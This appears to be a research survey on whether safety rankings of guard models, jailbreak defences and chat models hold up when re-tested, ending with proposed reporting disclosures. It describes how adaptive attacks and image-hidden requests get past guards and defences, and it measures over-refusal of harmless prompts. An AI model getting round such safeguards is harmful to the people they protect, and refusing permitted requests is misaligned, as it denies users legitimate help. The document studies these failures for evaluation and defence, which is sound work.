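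The leaderboard deliberately leaves out attacks that change in response to the model, because running them against every model and request would cost too much. It therefore can't distinguish Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, and a zero doesn't show that either would withstand an adaptive attacker. In biology, the random variants produced no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so that part of the test doesn't rank them. FAR.AI has held back some attacks and removed details of the successful ones from its public report. Developers, government bodies and established security researchers can request the full version.

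Even if every system eventually fails, measuring the effort needed to break each one can rank them and show improvements that a count of failures would miss. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that every system tested was vulnerable, but that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

### Refusals by the guard and refusals by the model

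Because the attack success rate also depends on the chat model behind a guard, the guard may get credit for the model's refusals.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) placed WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, in front of two models that also read images. They used 100 harmful prompts per test and counted the guard's blocks separately from the model's refusals. When the guard blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so counting those messages shows exactly how many prompts the guard blocked.

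| What WildGuard read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful text, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two cases can occur in real use. In the third, evaluators give the guard the plain request from the benchmark, which a deployed guard would never see. Giving it the plain request lowered the attack success rate from between 25% and 48% to 1%. For another defence, ECSO, the largest measured benefit was 63 points with the plain request. With the text the attacker had sent, it was 3 points and no longer significant.

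Researchers can make this mistake without noticing. Zhang and colleagues found that a reference implementation stored only one version of each prompt, so it could not distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. Four other published test programs had the same problem. If two papers handle this differently, comparing their scores may reverse the order of two defences even though both used the same prompts, models and scorer.

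Very different guards can also appear similar when the chat model itself is cautious. In a test that put harmful requests in images, one model refused 91 of 100 with a text-only guard and all 100 with a guard that reads images. The text-only guard had blocked none of the requests, and the other had blocked 99. With Pixtral 12B, a less cautious model, the difference was obvious. The attack success rate was 2% with the guard that reads images, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 60% with no guard.

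These findings held up when the researchers repeated the full campaign. They had measured how much three types of defence benefited from seeing the original request, on two models and with two kinds of disguise, which gives 12 gaps in attack success. The median change in a gap was 3 points. The guard again benefited a lot, ECSO less, and a defence that takes a majority vote over reworded prompts not at all. WildGuard's split with the disguised requests was also almost identical, at 28 to 30 blocks against 33 to 45 refusals by the model.

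### Defences that claimed less

Developers can object that an adaptive attack tests a claim they never made. The objection has some merit, because papers on defences make different kinds of claim. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) divides six defences into three with mathematical guarantees that hold under stated conditions and three supported by test results. The guarantee for Erase-and-Check, for example, covers only attacks that add a limited amount of text to the end of a harmful prompt.

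The team then tested the defences on six models using 100 jailbreak prompts that were already public and had not been adapted to any defence. Many of these prompts did not meet the conditions that the defences relied on. One filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials, and a monitor that reads whole conversations missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

These failures don't disprove the mathematics, and some don't contradict the original papers. The filter's developers had said it was for statistically unusual text, and the new prompts were fluent English. The monitor's result also depends on a decision rule that Pratap and colleagues chose, because the original paper had not specified one. But a company that installed either defence to stop jailbreaks in general would have been poorly protected, even against attackers who didn't adapt.

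By Nosek and Errington's standard, an adaptive re-test is a replication of the claim that a defence prevents jailbreaks, but not of the claim that it blocks a particular list or type of attack. The attackers in the 12-defence study had advantages that many real attackers lack, including ample computing power and, against filters, access to the filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still be useful against unsophisticated attackers. A buyer who worries only about such attackers could reasonably rely on static results, but most of the gaps between the defences' static results on the 80 shared scenarios were too small to show which one to buy.

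## How often rankings flipped, and which reporting practices went with it

A further search of preprints found no published count of how often safety rankings change when re-tested. The best available substitute is to code the scattered cases by common rules and compare them by type of re-test. Rankings rarely changed when testers varied only the number of items, but often changed when they took the items from an unfamiliar source.

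### Which cases count

A re-run enters the table below if it meets five conditions:

- Both tests include at least two of the same systems, in the same versions.
- The published figures are detailed enough to count reversed pairs, or include Kendall's tau.
- Both tests set out to measure the same thing. This excludes the agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared, which cover different risks with about 50 items each.
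- Something changed besides the summary metric. Re-ranking biology refusals by Youden's J, as Weidener and colleagues did, is a new reading of one test.
- The ranked systems are guard models, jailbreak defences or chat models. This excludes the largest reversal so far, 74% of pairs, because it concerned attacks.

A pair of systems counts if the two are not tied in either the original test or the re-run, however small the gap between them. The system that scores best on the study's own metric ranks first. Many re-runs changed several things at once, so each is listed under the change the researchers intended to make.

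*SSP-Bench* (2026) is a machine-written benchmark whose prompts depend on a "steering panel" of models. Regenerating the safety prompts with a much stronger panel, while keeping the rest of the procedure the same, barely changed how the benchmark ranked models. The tau between the two rankings was 0.928, which means about 4% of pairs were reversed.

The other case, *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), varied only the test settings. It ran three open models on 295 XSTest items under 48 combinations of prompt template, sampling setting, number of worked examples and scoring method. All six possible rankings of the three models occurred. For the least stable pair, 14 of the 48 combinations disagreed with the majority on which model ranked higher, so two combinations picked at random would disagree about that pair 42% of the time.

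### The cases

Score changes are in percentage points, and a dash marks a value not coded.

| Type | Re-run | Systems | Items, first and second test | Pairs reversed | First place | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged | Hu, samples against the full test | 5 | 350; 1,400 | 0.8% on average | Changed in at most 8% of draws | – |
| New items | *SSP-Bench*, regenerated prompts | – | – | 4% (tau 0.93) | – | 0.1 on average |
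| New items | Young, public and new prompts | 9 | 1,300; 145 | 17 of 36 (47%) | Changed | −7 to −57 |
| New items | Fomin, datasets left out of training | 4 | 105,000 in both | 2 of 5 (40%) | Held | −8 to −17 |
| New items | Akhi, public set and withheld attacks | 4 | 116; over 418 | 4 of 6 (67%) | Changed | −26 for the first winner |
| New items | Akinrele and Gowda, three new sets | 4 | – | 9 of 18 (50%) | Changed on all three | −32 to +21 |
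| New items | Shire and Kim, new subject areas | 3 | – | 1 of 3 (33%) | Held | −2 to −9 |
| Other mix | GuardBench and Kang and colleagues | 11 | 30,000+; 100,000+ | 12 of 55 (22%) | – | Over −80 for one guard |
| Other mix | GuardBench and Young | 5 | 30,000+; 1,445 | 6 of 10 (60%) | – | – |
| Other mix | Kang and colleagues and Young | 6 | 100,000+; 1,445 | 6 of 15 (40%) | – | – |
| Other mix | Kang and colleagues and Harsh and colleagues | 4 | 100,000+; 79,331 | 2 of 6 (33%) | Changed | – |
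| Other mix | Harsh and colleagues and Young | 4 | 79,331; 1,445 | 3 of 6 (50%) | Changed | −16 to +12 |
| Other mix | GuardBench, English and German | 15 | 30,000+ in each | 18 of 105 (17%) | – | – |
| Other mix | Harsh and colleagues, HarmBench and BeaverTails | 14 | 103; 11,553 | 8 of 87 (9%) | Held, from a tie | −44 to +36 |
| Other mix | Harsh and colleagues, HarmBench and RealToxicityPrompts | 14 | 103; 31,583 | 23 of 87 (26%) | Held, from a tie | −70 to +65 |
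| Other mix | Harsh and colleagues, looser and stricter labels | 14 | 79,331 in both | 40 of 89 (45%) | Changed | −38 to +12 |
| Other mix | Hu, one test set swapped for another | 5 | 200; 200 | 45 of 204 (22%) | Changed only with XSTest | 12 to 38 between a model's best and worst |
| Other mix | Hu, one of seven test sets dropped | 5 | 1,400; 1,200 | 0 of 70 | Held | – |
| Other mix | OpenAI, internal and two public sets | 6 | – | 6 of 29 (21%) | Changed on one, by 0.1 points | – |
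| Other mix | Zhang and colleagues, XSTest and four over-refusal sets | 8 | 250; 350 to 1,000 | 30 of 108 (28%) | Held on three of four | −11 to +67 |
| Other mix | Al Hasan and Biswas, XSTest and OR-Bench | 22 | 250; 80,000+ | 42 of 220 (19%) | – | +38 for one model |
| Scorer or setting | Xinran Zhang, 12 judge wordings | 6 | 400 in all | 29 of 957 (3%) | Held | 2 to 24 |
| Scorer or setting | Xinran Zhang, three judge models | 6 | 400 in all | 13% (tau 0.74) | – | Up to 25 |
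| Scorer or setting | Nguyen and colleagues, three scorers | 3 | 50 requests, 8 attacks | 0 of 9 | Held | −35 to −51 |
| Scorer or setting | Young, seven prompt templates | 5 | 1,445 in all | 28 of 210 (13%) | Held | 1 to 21 |
| Scorer or setting | Li, Fan and Zhuang, 48 set-ups | 3 | 295 in all | Up to 42% | Changed | – |
| Scorer or setting | Hu, answer letters swapped | 4 | 200 on each of three sets | 5 of 18 (28%) | Changed on two of three | 0 to 31 |
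| Scorer or setting | Hu, policy reworded | 4 | 200 on each of three sets | 2 of 18 (11%) | Changed on one of three | 0 to 24 |
| Scorer or setting | Beyer and colleagues, human check of o1 and Claude | 2 | 313 in both | 0 of 1 | Held | +5 and +11 |
| Scorer or setting | Röttger and colleagues, partial refusals counted | 5 | 250 in both | 0 of 10 | Held | Up to +22 |
| Attacker | Nasr and colleagues, static and adaptive attacks | 7 | 80 in both | 18 of 54 (33%) | Held | +49 to +89 with two of three models |
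| Attacker | Timm and colleagues, random and expert-chosen attacks | 4 | 1,000; 500 attack variants | 0 of 5 | Held, as a tie | – |

Several rows come from recounting published results. Hu, for example, gives false-alarm and miss rates for each model on each of the seven test sets. Averaging the two rates ranks the models on each set, and comparing the sets two at a time gives 204 untied pairs.

### Results by type of re-run

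| Type | Cases | Median share of pairs reversed | Range | First place changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged | 1 | – | 0.8% | Rarely, if at all |
| New items | 6 | 44% | 4% to 67% | 3 of 5 |
| Other mix | 14 | 24% | 0% to 60% | 6 of 9 |
| Scorer or setting | 9 | 7% | 0% to 28%, or up to 42% on XSTest | 3 of 8 |
| Attacker | 2 | – | 0% and 33% | 0 of 2 |

The median for scorers and settings leaves out the XSTest case from Li, Fan and Zhuang because it has only an upper limit. The medians summarize only the cases in the table and are not estimates for the whole field, since the cases are few and were chosen by availability.

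Rankings barely changed when *SSP-Bench* generated new items by the same procedure. The other five re-runs with new items used an unfamiliar kind of attack, subject or dataset, and at least a third of the pairs reversed in each. However, three of these five involve only three or four detectors trained for the study, so a single detector that generalises badly can produce most of the reversals.

Hu's data allow a cleaner comparison because the same five models appear throughout. Cutting the combined test to a quarter of its size reversed 0.8% of pairs and dropping one test set reversed none, but replacing one 200-item set with another reversed 22%. For these models, the choice of test set mattered far more than the number of items in the combined test.

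Li, Fan and Zhuang found a similar contrast on TruthfulQA, which is not in the table because it tests truthfulness. They drew three samples, each with 80% of their items, and in all four set-ups they checked, the three models kept the same order across samples, apart from one tie. The samples overlapped heavily, which made agreement more likely. Across all 48 set-ups, however, five of the six possible orders occurred.

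### How many reversals chance would produce

The first test's results also allow an estimate of how many pairs a re-run would reverse through sampling error alone. If nothing is known beforehand about the true gap between two systems,

chance of reversal = Φ(−d / √(s₁² + s₂²))

If errors in the measured lead follow a bell curve and both tests are the same size, a lead of one standard error in the first test reverses in the second 24% of the time. A barely significant lead, at 1.96 standard errors, reverses 8% of the time, and a lead of three standard errors reverses 2% of the time.

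Adding up these probabilities over all pairs gives the expected number of reversals. The next table shows this number for seven re-runs, using exact calculations where scores are close to 100%. The last column counts the reversed pairs whose gap was significant in both tests.

| Re-run | Pairs | Expected from chance | Reversed | Reversed and significant in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, public and new prompts | 36 | 3 | 17 | 7 |
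| XSTest and OR-Bench, eight models | 27 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| XSTest and PHTest, eight models | 27 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| HarmBench and BeaverTails, 14 guards | 87 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| HarmBench and RealToxicityPrompts, 14 guards | 87 | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Hu, one 200-item set for another | 204 | 15 | 45 | 5 |
| Static and adaptive attacks, two models | 38 | 6 | 12 | 0 |

For Hu's data, the expected number comes from the models' average error rates across all seven sets. All the estimates assume the systems' errors are independent, but systems tested on the same items tend to fail together, so the true expected numbers are probably somewhat lower.

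The five reversals between XSTest and OR-Bench are close to what chance would produce. Young's 17 reversals are almost six times the number expected by chance. In Hu's data, only five reversals are clear on their own, all of them between OLMo and Llama, but the total of 45 is three times the 15 expected by chance. Some of the other 40 must therefore reflect real differences between the test sets, although the data aren't sufficient to identify which ones.

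Between HarmBench and BeaverTails, eight pairs of guards reversed order, which is close to the number expected by chance. But chance should mostly reorder guards with nearly equal scores, and five of the eight reversals were between guards that HarmBench had clearly separated. In four of those five, DuoGuard or PoliteGuard did relatively better on BeaverTails. In the comparison with RealToxicityPrompts, 16 of the 23 reversals involved PoliteGuard or EthicalEye, the two small classifiers that do well on rude language.

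Sampling items cannot explain the reversals in the scorer and setting cases, because those re-runs kept the same items.

### Why the cases are not representative

Researchers often design a re-run to overturn a result. Nasr and colleagues picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to defeat each defence, and Young wrote prompts in styles that seemed likely to get past guards. Li, Fan and Zhuang looked for settings that would reverse a ranking. They found all six possible orders on XSTest, which shows that a tester could produce any of them, but not that testers commonly do.

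Benchmark creators have the opposite incentive, since they usually re-test their benchmarks to show that they are reliable. Three of the most stable results in the table come from such checks, one by the *SSP-Bench* team and two by Hu.

Re-runs that change the winner are probably easier to publish than re-runs that confirm it. If a quarter of all re-runs changed the winner, and those were twice as likely to be published, then 40% of published re-runs would show a change (0.5/1.25). Nobody knows how much more likely they really are to be published, because unpublished re-runs can't be counted.

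The 32 rows are not independent. Young, Hu, and Harsh and colleagues supply data for 14 of them, and at least nine rows use XSTest prompts. An unusual result in one of these sources can therefore affect several rows. For instance, Young had difficulty reading Granite Guardian's answers, which affects the comparisons with both GuardBench and Kang's test.

### Which features went with fragile rankings

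The table lists eight features a reader could check before trusting a ranking, graded by the strength of the evidence linking each to unstable rankings. "Shown by experiment" means someone varied the feature, or repeated a test under controlled conditions, and the ranking changed as expected. "Seen in several cases" means unstable rankings often had the feature, but other explanations remain.

| Feature of the original comparison | Evidence that it makes the order less stable |
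|---|---|
| A lead that is small relative to its standard error | Shown by experiment |
| A middle rank | Seen in several cases |
| Only harmful items | Seen in several cases |
| A static attack set | Only plausible for the order; shown by experiment for the scores |
| One scorer that nobody checked against people | Only plausible |
| No statement on training overlap | Only plausible |
| No confidence interval | Only plausible |
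| A test run by the developer of a ranked system | Only plausible |

#### Small leads and middle ranks

Changing the judge's wording can also reverse small leads. Xinran Zhang resampled HarmBench's items 1,000 times and checked, for each pair of models, how often at least two of the 12 judge wordings disagreed about the order. They disagreed in 84% of samples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average harmful rates were 2 points apart. Disagreement occurred in more than 1% of samples for all seven pairs with average gaps below 10 points, but for none of the eight pairs with larger gaps.

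That 10-point boundary is specific to the study. A much smaller gap can be reliable if the test is large, and a larger one can disappear when the prompts change. Llama Guard 4 led DuoGuard in recall on HarmBench, 92% to 69%, but DuoGuard led by 20 points on BeaverTails.

Middle-ranked models often change rank the most. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, the ranks of the six most stable of 13 models had standard deviations of at most 0.78 across test conditions. The other seven, with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5, had standard deviations of 1.30 to 2.57. A model in the middle has neighbours on both sides and often scores close to them, so small score gaps alone may explain the movement. In Young's template test, the unstable guards were the bottom three of five, which had similar scores.

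#### Harmful-only items

Seven of the 14 guards scored between 98% and 100% on the 103 HarmBench items that Harsh and colleagues kept. On BeaverTails, the same seven guards' scores spanned 13 points. The best guards can therefore score almost the same on a small set of obviously harmful requests, and later tests will separate them.

Leaving out harmless items can also change the winner, because classifiers are then compared on recall alone. On the full set of 79,331 prompts, ranking by recall instead of accuracy reverses 15 of 91 pairs and puts Nemotron in first place instead of Qwen3Guard. But rankings by recall can be stable. Only 9% of pairs reversed between HarmBench and BeaverTails, both of which contain only harmful items in this test.

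#### Static attacks

In the shared test by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones against every defence, so a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to the rate under a determined attack. The evidence that rankings change is weaker, because PIGuard kept first place and the static test had not clearly separated any of the pairs of defences that swapped order.

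#### Scorers and training overlap

Changing the scorer clearly changes scores and can reverse the order of pairs with close scores. But no study in the table compares rankings from scorers that were checked against human judgments with rankings from scorers that weren't, so it's unknown whether checking makes a ranking more durable. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, harmful rates varied least across prompt sets under JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details. Their average standard deviation was 5.6 points, compared with 14.2 under StrongREJECT's scorer. A precise rubric may explain this, but JailbreakBench's scorer also flags fewer answers, which leaves less room for variation.

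The evidence linking flipped rankings to training overlap is stronger than the evidence linking them to a missing statement about overlap. Deepset's detector came first on data from its own training source and last on Akhi's withheld attacks. A missing statement is a weaker sign because there may be no overlap to report, and a paper that discloses overlap may still publish a distorted ranking. Hu more usefully noted that WildGuard and Aegis had trained on data overlapping the test sets of the same names, and reported the overlapping results separately.

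#### Intervals and developers' own tests

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. Young reported one for every guard and ran paired significance tests, corrected for the 45 possible comparisons. Qwen3Guard was significantly ahead of every other guard on the full test but ranked only fifth of nine on the new prompts. Leaving out intervals makes a narrow lead harder for readers to spot but doesn't change its size.

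A developer has an incentive to choose tests that favour its own system, and knows how to run that system better than it knows how to run its rivals'. *DynaGuard* (2025), which introduces a family of guard models, reports how much each guard's F1 varied across two to six runs with different random seeds. The standard deviations for the three DynaGuard models never exceeded 1.4 points, while ShieldGemma's ranged from 5.3 to 11.9. WildGuard's stayed below 2 points on the six public test sets but reached 18.6 on DynaBench, the DynaGuard team's own test.

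ShieldGemma's standard deviation on XSTest was 11.2 points, and noise that large could decide a comparison. If ShieldGemma were truly 10 points better than a perfectly consistent rival, the rival would still win about 19% of single runs. DynaGuard's rivals may be less consistent than it is, or the set-up may have suited DynaGuard better. To find out, a neutral team would have to run all the guards with their recommended settings. In OpenAI's comparison of o1 with Claude, human checks cut o1's lead but did not reverse it.

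### Why a regression would not help

These cases can't support a regression that estimates how much each of the eight features contributes while holding the others constant. The 32 rows draw on about 20 sources, several of which appear in more than one row, and the features tend to occur together. For instance, a paper that uses a small static attack set often also relies on a single scorer and gives no interval.

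If researchers mainly re-test rankings they already distrust, the features that arouse distrust will appear to predict reversals even if they have no effect. Adding more cases chosen the same way would not fix this. The reversals are also not all comparable, since a reversal under a new scorer and one under an adaptive attack have different causes.

### A study that could answer the question

A proper census would start from published comparisons rather than published re-runs. Researchers would list every paper and leaderboard from a given year that ranks at least two guard models, defences or chat models on safety, then draw a random sample. From each one, they would take the system that the abstract presents as best and its closest rival. Before testing, they would register the pair, the metric, the cut-offs and how they would treat unreadable answers.

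The main re-run would use 1,300 new items for each pair, drawn from the original source or written to the original instructions. In the earlier example of guards with accuracies of 85% and 82%, a paired test of this size has 80% power to detect the difference and ranks the worse guard first less than 1% of the time. Nearly all reversals between such guards would therefore reflect an error in the original ranking or a real change between the old and new items.

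The number of comparisons needed depends on the reversal rate, which nobody knows. If the rate is about 20%, a sample of 400 comparisons would include about 80 reversals. That is ten for each of the eight features, which meets a common rule of thumb for this kind of regression. The 95% margin of error for the overall rate would be 3.9 percentage points.

Many papers use the same test sets, which reduces the information in the sample. If each set is used by five papers on average and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, the design effect is 1.4 and the margin of error grows to 4.6 points. Distinguishing a reversal rate of 15% from one of 30% would then take about 165 comparisons with a given feature and 165 without it, so 400 comparisons would be enough for any reasonably common feature.

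Some systems will no longer be available. If a quarter of the comparisons can't be repeated, the researchers would have to draw 534 to complete 400. They should publish the number they could not run. The main re-run would require about 1.04 million answers (400 × 2 × 1,300), a fifth of the number Beyer and colleagues scored when they compared two judges.

The team could then re-score the saved answers with a second scorer checked against human ratings, which would separate the effect of the scorer from that of the items. Adaptive attacks cost much more, so the team might apply them to a random sample of 50 of the jailbreak defences. At a reversal rate of 20%, the margin of error for that sample would be about 11 points.

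## What a published comparison should disclose at minimum

Until someone runs such a census, readers have to judge each ranking from what its publishers disclose. Ten disclosures would have exposed most of the failures described so far. Most of these disclosures take almost no effort, because the testers already have the information.

### What existing proposals ask for

Beyer and colleagues recommend that safety papers base their main claims on full test sets, and suggest that each new set come with a small fixed subset for quick experiments. They say papers should state the chat template, the numeric precision and how the software splits text into tokens. Researchers should compare attacks at equal effort or equal success rates, report over-refusal for every defence, and use more than one scorer. They should also check about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence.

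Nguyen and colleagues also ask for validated scorers and equal limits on the number of answers. They say researchers comparing scorers should run them all on the same saved answers. If a program picks the best of several answers, the human check has to cover both the selection and the final verdict, because choosing among many answers can multiply false alarms. Their own test used 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates.

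Kaur's template is the most demanding, with 22 fields for each model and each category of harm. It is meant for null results, in which a test finds no harmful answers. One field defines what counts as a trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts and adjusts each one to the last reply has run one trial, not 100. Two other fields give the procedure's success rates against an unsafe model and an acceptable one. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one (90%/10%). If the attack instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 1.5 (15%/10%), and a failed attack is weak evidence of safety.

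The template's formula for effective sample size wrongly uses the number of answers per prompt as the cluster size. With one answer per prompt, it returns the full number of prompts even if many are paraphrases. It would count the 520 clustered prompts in Kaur's own example as 520 independent prompts, although they are equivalent to only about 153.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), has a much shorter list of five minimum disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which gives advice on designing, running and reporting tests, Anthropic acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on tests someone built.

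Mozilla.ai, a software developer, enforces some disclosures automatically. In the record format described in its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, every score for a guard model comes with the dataset revision, the label mapping (which label counts as a detection), the metric, the cut-off policy and the test software. Its program compares two scores only if all five match, so it never ranks an F1 score at a fixed cut-off against one at the best possible cut-off.

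Each record also has a contamination flag. Mozilla.ai's example sets it for deepset's injection detector, whose training data included the test set. But the flag is not among the five fields that must match, so a contaminated score could appear in the same column as clean ones. The example record has no field for the number of items.

### Exact counts are rare

In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. This is presumably the four flagged prompts out of 328 in the Claude 2 model card, one of the nine documents. None of the documents gave the information about correlated answers needed to interpret such a rate.

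A comparison should report the counts behind its percentages. A harm rate of 1% could mean one harmful answer in 100 or ten in 1,000. The upper limit of the exact 95% interval is 5.4% in the first case and 1.8% in the second.

### Ten disclosures

| Disclosure | A problem it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact counts, and which items the test used | The 100 prompts missing from Young's total |
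| 2. An interval for each difference, from a paired comparison | A lead for o1 over Claude on XSTest that may be due to chance |
| 3. The harmful share, recall and false-alarm rate | A top rank on recall for a guard that flags 46% of harmless prompts |
| 4. How the testers set the cut-off and treated unclear verdicts | A fall from first to tenth on recall if Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counts as safe |
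| 5. Known overlap with training data | A first place for deepset's detector on data from its own training source |
| 6. The scorer's version, and how people checked it | A translation attack that came first under two scorers and last under a third |
| 7. The prompt template and numeric precision | Success rates from 47% to 85% for the same attack on the same model |
| 8. The attack budget, and whether the attacker adapted | Defences that looked nearly perfect until attackers adapted |
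| 9. Who ran the test, who paid, and who could change the report | A possible advantage for developers who test their own guards |
| 10. Each system's verdict on each item, where release is safe | Overlapping failures that outsiders need to know about for a paired test |

The tenth disclosure is a file that lists each item's identifier, its correct label and every system's classification. Anyone can use it to calculate the counts, error rates and paired intervals, which cover most of the first three disclosures.

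The second item specifies differences because separate intervals can mislead. ISED gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly, and says that their overlapping intervals may leave no reason to prefer either. This is correct for those scores, because even if the second model got everything right that the first did, the disagreements would split 4 to 0 and p would be 0.125. If the second model got 90 right instead, the intervals would still overlap (74% to 89% and 83% to 94%), but a 7-to-0 split would be significant (p = 0.016).

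A comparison should disclose how each cut-off was chosen as well as its value. Shire and Kim chose the cut-off for each of their own detectors to maximise F1 on a separate set of prompts. Across five training runs of DeBERTa with different random seeds, the best cut-off ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a cut-off copied from one run could be badly wrong for another.

The ninth disclosure covers control as well as money. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provide a good example in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They state that their review relied only on Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. They also state that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback led to minor changes but no new conclusions.

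### What costs nothing and what needs new work

Eight of the ten disclosures require only records that the testers already have, or simple calculations from them. The exceptions are training overlap and the human check of the scorer. Running an adaptive attack can also take considerable resources, but testers who used only a fixed list of prompts can say so in one sentence.

For training overlap, "unknown" is an acceptable answer, but "no overlap found" is acceptable only if someone looked.

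The human check takes more effort, but careful sampling makes it more informative. Suppose a scorer flags 20% of a model's answers. People then read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged answers, chosen at random, and judge 40 of the flagged ones and one of the unflagged ones to be harmful. The corrected harm rate is

0.20 × 40/50 + 0.80 × 1/50 = 17.6%

The check adds a standard error of about 1.9 points. Estimating the rate from 100 random answers would give a standard error of 3.8 points. If two models have similar results and people read 100 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so the check would usually detect a scorer that favours one model by 8 points but often miss one that favours it by 3.

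### Applying the list to Young's test

Young's comparison of ten guard models is a useful test case because it already includes confidence intervals, paired significance tests and software versions, which many comparisons leave out.

| Disclosure | What the paper gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and items | 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful | Counts of correct answers, and the text of most new prompts |
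| Paired intervals | An interval for each guard, and paired tests against the leader | Intervals for the differences, and counts of disagreements |
| Harmful share and error rates | Both error rates for the full test | Both error rates for public and new prompts separately |
| Cut-offs and unclear verdicts | A description of the program that reads the guards' verdicts | How the program treats Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label |
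| Training overlap | A general warning about contamination | Which guards trained on which public sources |
| Scorer and human check | Agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts | The number of labellers |
| Template and precision | Sampling settings, answer length and 16-bit precision | The system prompts for the main test |
| Attack budget | One attempt with each fixed prompt | Whether early results influenced the new prompts |
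| Who ran and paid | The author's university | Who provided the computing, because the acknowledgement has a placeholder instead of a name |
| Verdicts on each item | Nothing | All of them |

Young could probably fill most of these gaps from existing records. The missing counts matter most, because some published figures are inconsistent. For example, Young gives WildGuard's accuracy on the 145 new prompts as 41.5%, but no whole number of correct answers produces that figure. Sixty correct answers would give 41.4%, and 61 would give 42.1%.

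WildGuard's results on public and new prompts imply about 1,192 correct answers in total, while its results on harmful and harmless prompts imply 1,197. The other eight guards with separate results have consistent figures. The discrepancy is only 0.3 points of accuracy and may be a slip, but readers can't find its source without the counts.

The prompt counts by source are also inconsistent. One table lists 500 prompts from one jailbreak collection and 200 from another, but the error analysis lists 401 and 299.

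Counts of disagreements would also let readers check the significance tests. Young reports that Qwen3Guard's lead over every other guard is significant at p < 0.001. Qwen3Guard made 213 errors and gave about 35 more correct answers than WildGuard, so its lead over WildGuard can be that significant only if WildGuard made at least about 174 of the same errors. That is possible, but readers can't confirm it from the published figures.

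### Printing ties instead of ranks

A leaderboard could show the range of ranks that its data support:

best possible rank = 1 + number of systems that are significantly better

worst possible rank = total number of systems − number that are significantly worse

Here are the results for Young's ten guards, treating their errors as independent and testing each pair at the 5% level:

| Guard model | Accuracy | Usual rank | Possible ranks |
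|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 1 | 1–2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 2 | 1–3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 3 | 2–3 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 4 | 4–6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7% | 5 | 4–6 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 6 | 4–6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% | 7 | 7–8 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 8 | 7–8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4% | 9 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community) | 38.0% | 10 | 10 |

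Most of the table falls into clear tied groups, but the first three guards do not. WildGuard is tied with both Qwen3Guard and Granite, yet Qwen3Guard is significantly ahead of Granite. A range of ranks can show this difference, which a single group of three would hide. If Young's paired tests are right, Qwen3Guard is alone in first place and the other two share second and third.

If all ten guards were equally good, testing each of the 45 pairs at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. At Young's corrected threshold of 0.11%, LlamaGuard-3-1B's range in the table would widen to 4–8.

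These ranges account only for sampling error on one mix of prompts. On the 145 new prompts, LlamaGuard-3-1B, both Granite models and WildGuard would share first place, without Qwen3Guard.

### Objections

The ten disclosures set no minimum number of items, so a 50-prompt test can meet all of them. This matters because small tests make research faster and cheaper, and a strict reporting standard might discourage them. But Beyer and colleagues point out that small, inconsistent subsets don't always save work overall. When each paper chooses its own subset, later researchers have to re-run every competing method to make a fair comparison.

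Choosing items statistically can make small tests more informative. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). Their method estimates how informative each item is, then chooses the next one based on the model's earlier answers. For several benchmarks, about ten items were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

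But ten items are still too few to rank close competitors, and a simple paired test is impossible if the method gives each model different items. Papers that use the method should therefore include the selection rule and the items each model received.

Disclosure is harder when test items are private, as Gray Swan's are. Shire and Kim object that the documentation of two published injection detectors reports scores that nobody else can check, because the test sets are private. For their own benchmark, they published checksums, short codes that change if a file changes. A tester with private items could publish a checksum before the test and release the items once they are retired, so that others could confirm the items hadn't changed.

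ISED recommends withholding part of a test set and comparing results on the public and private parts. This works only if the private part is large. In the earlier example, contamination raised a guard's accuracy from 80% to 86%. With 400 public and 100 private items, the standard error of the difference is 4.4 points, so a 6-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 items in each part, the standard error is 1.7 points.

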